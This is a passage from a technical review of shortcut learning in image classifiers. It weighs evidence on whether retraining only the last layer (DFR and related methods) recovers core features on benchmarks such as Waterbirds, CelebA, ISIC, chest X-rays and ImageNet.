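| Waterbird on land | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 96.5% | 95.1% |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy under ERM, and on ISIC that group gains 21 points. Worst-group accuracy is usually defined as the lowest group accuracy for each model. By that definition it rises by only 13 points, from 64.4% to 77.7%, because benign lesions without a patch become the worst group after retraining.

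The gap between backgrounds within each class is a more direct sign of reliance on the shortcut. On Waterbirds, DFR reduces this gap from 13.1 to 4.2 points for landbirds and from 23.7 to 2.5 points for waterbirds. The remaining landbird gap is more than five times its standard error, so the refitted classifier probably still uses the background a little. The remaining waterbird gap could be due to chance.

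After DFR on ISIC, accuracy is higher on images with patches in both classes, by 18 points for benign lesions and 13 for malignant ones. If the classifier still took a patch as a sign of a benign lesion, patches would lower its accuracy on malignant lesions. Pasted patches may look different from real ones, in which case the refit could learn a new shortcut from the reweighting set, that a pasted patch means malignant and a real one benign. A classifier that ignored patches could also show this pattern if the photographs with patches happened to be easier to classify.

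The activation maps are the paper's main evidence. A ResNet-50 averages its features over positions in the image before the last layer, so a heat map can show how much each position contributes to the score. On benign lesions with patches, DFR moved most of the activity to the lesion, but in some images the patch still contributed to the score.

Le and colleagues examined individual neurons, the numbers that make up the embedding. DFR set 96% of the weights to zero on ISIC and 65% on Waterbirds. Some of the neurons it gave zero weight responded to patches or image edges and hardly at all to lesions. Of the neurons with large weights, some responded only to the lesion, while others responded to the lesion in images without a patch but to the patch in images with one.

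A layer refitted on balanced data can still use the shortcut through mixed neurons, which respond to both the core feature and the shortcut. Suppose the core reading in the worked example also picks up the shortcut, so that $z_1=y+0.5a+\varepsilon_1$, while $z_2$ is still $a+\varepsilon_2$. With unlimited balanced data, the best layer gives $z_2$ a negative weight to cancel most of the shortcut in $z_1$, and accuracy is 81% in the minority groups and 86% in the majority groups. If a strong L1 penalty sets the weight of $z_2$ to zero, nothing cancels the shortcut, and accuracy is 69% in the minority groups and 93% in the majority groups. Switching off the neurons that respond only to the shortcut can therefore increase reliance on it.

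The neuron-level evidence is only suggestive. It consists of selected examples, and another neuron may cancel the effect of one that responds to patches. Le and colleagues caution that activation maps may be inaccurate and that the ISIC findings may not generalize. They also leave open whether the logistic regression selected neurons poorly or ERM never learned the core features well enough.

### Chest X-rays, where the refit had little to correct

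On CXR-14, the chest X-ray dataset in which the drain is the shortcut, Izmailov and colleagues found that the refit often failed to improve the network and behaved less consistently than on the other datasets. They suggest the network already weights its features correctly. No healthy patient in the data has a drain, so treating a drain as a sign of disease never causes a false alarm, and a refit can't be expected to help much.

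The worst-group score supports the same conclusion. It measures how well the classifier ranks sick patients without a drain above healthy patients, who also have no drain, so changing the weight on the drain feature has little effect. Features that represent the lung more clearly would improve the score, and so would better weights on the existing lung features. The refit had 10,714 healthy patients to learn those weights from, but only 204 sick patients without a drain.

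A network trained end to end with class balancing scored 71.3% with its own last layer and 72.5% after a refit, while the refitted ERM network scored 71.6%. These scores are far below 100%, and reweighting improved them little. This may mean that the embedding represents the disease poorly, but a shortage of examples would produce much the same results.

### Telling a badly fitted layer from missing features

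The most direct way to test whether the refitted layer or the embedding limits accuracy is to enlarge the reweighting set. With equal classes, the formula from Stromberg and colleagues gives 83.7% accuracy for an embedding with $s=1$ and 50 refit examples per dimension, and 83.1% for one with $s=1.5$ and only two examples per dimension. With five times as many examples, the weaker embedding reaches 84.0% and the stronger one 91.8%. If accuracy keeps rising as the set grows, the refitted layer was limiting it, but if accuracy levels off, the embedding is the more likely limit, provided that the examples are new to the network and the groups have suitable weights.

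With a fixed reweighting set, trying other last layers can show that the embedding is better than the refit suggested, but not that it is worse. If whitening, another penalty or the network's original last layer does better on the same embeddings, the refit was at fault. This happened with the early-stopped Group DRO network on CivilComments, whose original last layer beat the refit by three points. If nothing does better, the cause remains unclear. Accuracy on the reweighting examples doesn't help identify it when the layer has more weights than examples, because the layer can then fit them perfectly whatever the features are.

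Kirichenko and colleagues ran a comparison that comes close to testing a larger reweighting set. By keeping the minority examples out of the first stage, they could refit on up to 5,548 balanced CelebA portraits instead of 728, and on 9,126 MultiNLI pairs instead of 3,678. Worst-group accuracy stayed within two points of the usual refit on both datasets. The comparison isn't clean, because these networks had trained on less data and had already seen the majority examples, but it gives no evidence that a shortage of refit examples is the main limit on either benchmark.

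Waterbirds has far fewer refit examples per weight than MultiNLI, though its reweighting set would be easy to enlarge because its images are composites. Pasting each held-out bird onto many land and water backgrounds would remove most chance associations between birds and scenery. But this would add no new birds, so if accuracy levelled off, the cause could still be the small number of waterbirds rather than the features.

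## Core information that does not reach the last layer

Retraining the last layer cannot recover a feature that the embedding lacks, no matter how many balanced examples are used. The feature may be missing because the network never computed it, or because an early layer computed it and a later one discarded it. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so later layers cannot restore discarded information.

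*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) gives a good reason to refit at the end of the network. Alain and Bengio fitted a linear classifier to every layer and found that the classes became easier to separate with depth. But they measured separability on the task that the network had trained on. If a shortcut already predicts most training labels, training does little to make the later layers preserve a core feature that the output hardly uses.

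### Refitting on features from every layer

Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, let the new classifier draw on the whole network:

1. Train a ResNet-50 by ERM on the unbalanced training set, as in DFR.
2. Join the features of all layers into one long vector and fit a linear classifier to it on group-balanced data.
3. Score every feature by the size of its weights and keep a small top fraction.
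4. Freeze the network and fit a new linear classifier to the selected features, again on balanced data.

The selection in steps 2 and 3 comes from Head2Toe, a method for adapting pretrained networks to new tasks. It minimizes

$$L(W)+\lambda\sum_j \|W_j\|_2$$

where $L$ is the classification loss and $W_j$ is the vector of weights that connect feature $j$ to the classes. This penalty, the group lasso, tends to push all the weights of a weak feature to zero together. The length $\|W_j\|_2$ of what remains is the feature's score. The table gives the mean WGA over five runs.

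| Benchmark | DFR | Features from all layers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% | 88.6% | +2.6 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3% | 69.7% | +2.4 |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% | 90.9% | −1.9 |

Hameed and colleagues explain the gains by arguing that networks can discard key attributes towards the last layer. On HAM10000, most of the selected features came from the late layers, and the paper reports a similar pattern on the other datasets. If the explanation is right, the ResNet-50 computed useful information about hair colour and lost some of it only near the end.

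The gains from using all layers are too uncertain to establish that some core information does not reach the last layer. On HAM10000, the difference is smaller than the standard deviation of DFR's own score (2.6 points). On CelebA, it amounts to about five portraits if blond men are the worst group, and the two methods used different feature extractors. The listed settings are 6 epochs of ERM training for the DFR network and 20 for the all-layer network, with 50 and 300 epochs, respectively, for the final classifier.

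The CelebA baseline is also low. Kirichenko and colleagues reported 88.3% for DFR, level with the all-layer result, and 86.0% without the L1 penalty. Hameed and colleagues' DFR settings include a penalty on squared weights but no L1 penalty, so part of their gain may come from discarding unhelpful features, which the original DFR already does.

A third method in the same comparison kept the usual embedding and adjusted only the scale and shift parameters of the network's normalization layers. It matched DFR on CelebA but was 3.7 points worse on Waterbirds and 13.7 points worse on HAM10000.

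### More features or earlier features

A classifier with more features to choose from may do better even if the network never discarded anything. The earlier calculation with 400 weak features showed that a linear layer can combine many weak signals into an accurate one. Early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, and some of these will help detect blond hair whether or not the network ever represented hair colour as such. Hameed and colleagues did not control for the number of features, which they could have done by adding the same number from the last layer of a second network.

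Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, come closer to separating the two explanations because they fit each classifier to a single layer. They froze publicly available networks, fitted a linear classifier to every layer and compared the best earlier layer with the last one. They did this with balanced held-out data and with the original biased training data, but used held-out data to choose the layer even in the biased case. MultiCelebA is a variant of CelebA with more than one shortcut.

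| Data for the classifier | Layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiCelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, held out | last | 92.9% | 88.6% | 76.4% |
| | best earlier | 93.0% | 89.7% | 79.6% |
| Biased training data | last | 79.4% | 56.0% | 20.8% |
| | best earlier | 87.1% | 82.0% | 46.0% |

With balanced data, using the earlier layers barely improves accuracy on Waterbirds and gains about two correctly classified portraits on CelebA. The last layer of these networks therefore holds nearly all the linearly decodable information about the core feature that any single layer holds. Only MultiCelebA shows a clear loss from using the last layer alone.

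The much larger gains with biased data must have another cause, since the CelebA embedding that gave 56.0% gives 88.6% when the classifier trains on balanced new images. Uselis and Oh suggest that the last layer is overspecialized to the training set, possibly because the network memorized minority examples. To check, they measured how far each group's test examples lie from its training examples at each layer, relative to the distances among the training examples. For minority groups on CelebA and MultiCelebA, this mismatch was largest at the last layer, which agrees with the earlier evidence that a refit does badly on minority examples the network has already seen.

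An earlier layer can differ very little from the last one. On Waterbirds, layer 7 of the ResNet-50 reached 86.7% with biased data, compared with 79.4% for layer 8. According to the paper's list of the network's parts, layer 8 only averages the output of layer 7 over positions in the image. A classifier that reads all of layer 7 can reproduce any classifier on layer 8 and can also weight positions differently. So most of the Waterbirds gain comes from reading the same features before they are averaged.

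The strongest evidence of discarded information comes from a dataset of coloured digits, labelled by whether the digit is 5 or higher. Some of the labels are wrong, and colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does. With plenty of balanced data, the best earlier layer of a ResNet-18 beat the last layer by 16.8 points. Uselis and Oh chose the best earlier layer using the test data, which favours the earlier layers, but choosing among a handful of layers can't produce a gap that size.

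The reported findings were also similar after controlling for the number of features and with nonlinear classifiers, which weakens the "more features" explanation. On the same digits, a vision transformer gained only 1.1 points. Whether a network drops the core feature therefore depends on its architecture as well as the data.

### Backgrounds and textures on ImageNet

The results for networks trained on ordinary photographs are less clear. In the earlier nine-class test by Kirichenko and colleagues, the ImageNet ResNet-50 was 92% accurate on objects alone and 86% on objects with random backgrounds. This suggests that its embedding describes the object well enough but that the background interferes.

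The refit on random backgrounds cut the share of images assigned to the background's class from 14.8% to 11.2%, which removes only a quarter of these errors. (The 14.8% is slightly more than the total error of a classifier with 86% accuracy, so the two figures probably don't describe exactly the same images.)

Another test gives a somewhat better result. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the background of each test image with seven alternatives, including a painting, a background from another photograph and plain colours, and counted how often the prediction stayed the same.

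| Images for the last layer | Predictions unchanged by a new background |
|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 87.5% |
| Random backgrounds | 92.4% |
| Both kinds | 93.1% |

Refitting the last layer removed about two fifths of the changes in prediction. The refit used up to 45,000 images of each kind for 2048 features, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the rest. But Kirichenko and colleagues did not train a whole network on the random backgrounds, so the remaining errors could be due either to information missing from the embedding or to the difficulty of the task.

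In the texture experiments, refitting the last layer on stylized images raised shape bias only from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

Both changes lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The refit lowered it from 76.0% to 65.1%, a loss of 10.9 points for a 12.6-point gain in shape bias. Full training lowered it to 60.3%, a loss of 15.7 points for a 60-point gain. If the embedding represented shape as well as texture, a refit should have been able to shift decisions towards shape while losing about as much accuracy per point of shape bias as full training did. Mixing ordinary images back in reduces the refit's accuracy loss to 1.5 points, but shape bias then rises by only 9.2 points, to 30.6%.

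The results also depend on the type of unfamiliar image. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of the ImageNet classes, such as drawings and sculptures. The original network was 23.8% accurate on it. Training the whole network on both kinds of image raised this to 27.6%, and refitting only the last layer raised it to 27.2%. On images with blur and noise, however, the refit had achieved only 15% of the gain from full training. The ImageNet embedding apparently contained most of the information needed to classify the renditions but little of what would have made the network resistant to corruption.

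A larger network did not close the gap. For a vision transformer pretrained on the extended version of ImageNet, retraining the last layer on both kinds of image raised shape bias from 36% to 39.9% and accuracy on ordinary images from 79.2% to 79.7%.

Despite these figures, the ResNet-50 embedding seems to represent shape, though weakly. Kirichenko and colleagues cite work by Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, who could partly decode shape from the features of ImageNet networks.

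### When the core feature is noisier than the shortcut

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022) conclude in *Freeze then Train* that ordinary training learns the core feature weakly when that feature predicts the training labels less reliably than the shortcut does.

In their model, the label is a core signal plus noise of variance $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$. In the training data the shortcut is the label plus noise of variance $\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$, and in the test data it is noise alone. The predictor with the smallest training error gives the core signal a weight of $\alpha$ and the shortcut a weight of $1-\alpha$, where

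$$\alpha=\frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2+\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

The network's features tend towards the same mixture. A network that has learned only this one combination leaves a refit with nothing to do except rescale it. To restore the core signal to its full weight, the new layer must divide everything by $\alpha$, which multiplies the shortcut's noise as well. The test error then becomes

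$$\frac{\eta_{\text{core}}^2}{2}\left(1+\frac{\eta_{\text{core}}^2}{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}\right)$$

and $\eta_{\text{core}}^2/2$ is the lowest error possible. If the shortcut's noise has twice the standard deviation of the core noise, then $\alpha=0.8$ and the error is 1.25 times the minimum. If the core noise has twice the standard deviation of the shortcut's, then $\alpha=0.2$. The refit must scale everything up five times, which gives the shortcut's noise a weight of 4, and the error is five times the minimum.

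A network with several features can do better, because a new layer can recombine them. Ye and colleagues prove for a two-layer linear network that the first formula is an upper limit on the error after long training when the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise. When the core noise is larger, they prove that the error stays above the minimum by a factor that depends on the learned weights and is at most $1+\eta_{\text{core}}^2/2\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$, or 3 in the second example.

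The two-feature example from the earlier sections also had a noisier core reading, but the refit still reached the best possible accuracy because the embedding kept the two readings separate. The theory of Ye and colleagues covers networks whose embeddings do not keep them separate.

One experiment tested this idea by giving some Waterbirds images the wrong label. In the original training set, the background disagrees with the label in 5% of images, while the bird almost always matches it. The experiment flipped up to 10% of the labels while keeping the background's disagreement rate at 5%. The reweighting set also had noisy labels, but the test labels were correct. The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA) after refitting the last layer on three feature extractors.

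| Labels flipped | ImageNet features, no training on Waterbirds | ERM on Waterbirds | Freeze then Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| 2% | 92.9% | 93.6% | 93.6% |
| 4% | 92.6% | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| 6% | 93.0% | 90.8% | 92.8% |
| 8% | 92.7% | 88.5% | 92.7% |
| 10% | 93.1% | 87.6% | 92.4% |

Training on Waterbirds with no flipped labels improved the features by 1.8 points over those of a network that had never seen the dataset. With 10% of labels flipped, training made them 5.5 points worse. Training goes from helping to hurting between 4% and 6% flipped labels, close to the 5% of training images whose background doesn't match the bird. Noisy labels in the reweighting set can't explain this, because that noise was the same for every feature extractor and the features not trained on Waterbirds held steady at about 93%.

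However, a network that trains for 100 epochs also memorizes many of the flipped labels, which could damage its features regardless of the shortcut. Accuracy had already begun to fall at 2%, which is as consistent with memorization as with the theory.

The CelebA results support the direction of the claim but not the threshold. Ye and colleagues removed most of the women who weren't blond, so gender disagreed with hair colour in only 6% of cases. Training on this data improved the features by 2.5 points with correct labels and by 0.5 points with 10% of labels flipped, so label noise reduced the benefit but did not make training harmful.

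These scores are not comparable with those in earlier sections. Ye and colleagues define groups by the shortcut alone, so each group contains both landbirds and waterbirds. In their Waterbirds test set, a classifier that always predicted "landbird" would be 77.8% accurate in both groups. CVaR-DRO, one of the robust training methods they tried, had a worst-group and average accuracy of exactly 77.8% once they had flipped at least 6% of the labels. CVaR-DRO concentrates on the examples with the highest loss, many of which now had wrong labels.

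They tested the widest range of noise levels on their own version of the car-and-truck Dominoes images. They flipped between 0% and 20% of the labels for each half of the image and started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Training raised the accuracy after refitting the last layer by up to 6.7 points when the vehicles were the more reliable half, and lowered it by up to 12 points when the digits were. These results are better evidence for the theory than those on Waterbirds because they varied the two noise levels separately.

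Freeze then Train prevents the training labels from affecting some features. It compresses the pretrained features with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance without using labels, and freezes the result as a quarter of the new embedding. ERM then trains the other three quarters. On Waterbirds with 10% flipped labels, this recovered 4.8 of the 5.5 points lost. Compressing the final embedding to 64 numbers made almost no difference (93.2% against 93.1%, averaged over noise levels), so the benefit can't come from having more features.

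The method has little to preserve if the network starts from random weights or the core feature is too complex for unsupervised learning. Ye and colleagues expect it to do no better than ERM in those cases.

### Present, dropped or never learned

A low score after a last-layer refit can have several causes, and a badly fitted layer is worth ruling out first, for example with more balanced data or the whitening that Holstege and colleagues propose. The evidence can then distinguish three states of the core feature.

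| State of the core feature | Refit of the final embedding | Refit of earlier layers | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | close to a network trained without the shortcut | little or no better | new last layer |
| Computed but dropped | poor | clearly better at one of them | classifier on that layer |
| Never learned | poor | no better than before training | new training |

CelebA is the best example of a core feature that is present in the final embedding. Refitting the last layer on that embedding comes close to full robust training. Training on CelebA contributes 15 points of that result, and no earlier layer adds more than about one point. The core feature is also present for Waterbirds, but it comes mostly from ImageNet pretraining.

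Two conditions must hold to show that a network computed a feature and then dropped it. A classifier trained on an earlier layer must be more accurate than one trained on the final embedding, with ample balanced data and the same number of features. It must also be more accurate than one trained on the same layer of the network before training, because otherwise the earlier layer may only contain general-purpose filters that suit the task. The ResNet-18 on coloured digits meets the first condition and is the clearest case so far, while the all-layer gains of Hameed and colleagues meet neither.

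"Never learned" is the hardest of the three to establish. It requires showing that the feature can't be recovered from any layer, and that the same architecture can learn it when trained without the shortcut. The cars and trucks in the MNIST-CIFAR images may be an example, since refitting the last layer worked little better than it did on a network trained only on digits. However, Kirichenko and colleagues refitted only on the final embedding, so an earlier layer could still have held information about the vehicles.

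*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) quotes a hypothesis from Hermann and Lampinen that a feature's decodability in an untrained network might predict how much of it survives training on another task. A feature that was easy to decode before training may look learned afterward even if training only preserved it.

In Waterbirds with flipped labels, the pretrained embedding contained the bird feature, and training weakened it. Detecting this requires comparing the same layer before and after training. Refitting a classifier on the outputs of earlier layers would then show whether the network still computes the feature somewhere. The texture results on ImageNet need the same test, because the weak shape information in the final embedding could be all that the ResNet-50 ever learned about shape, or what was left after the later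 layers favoured texture.
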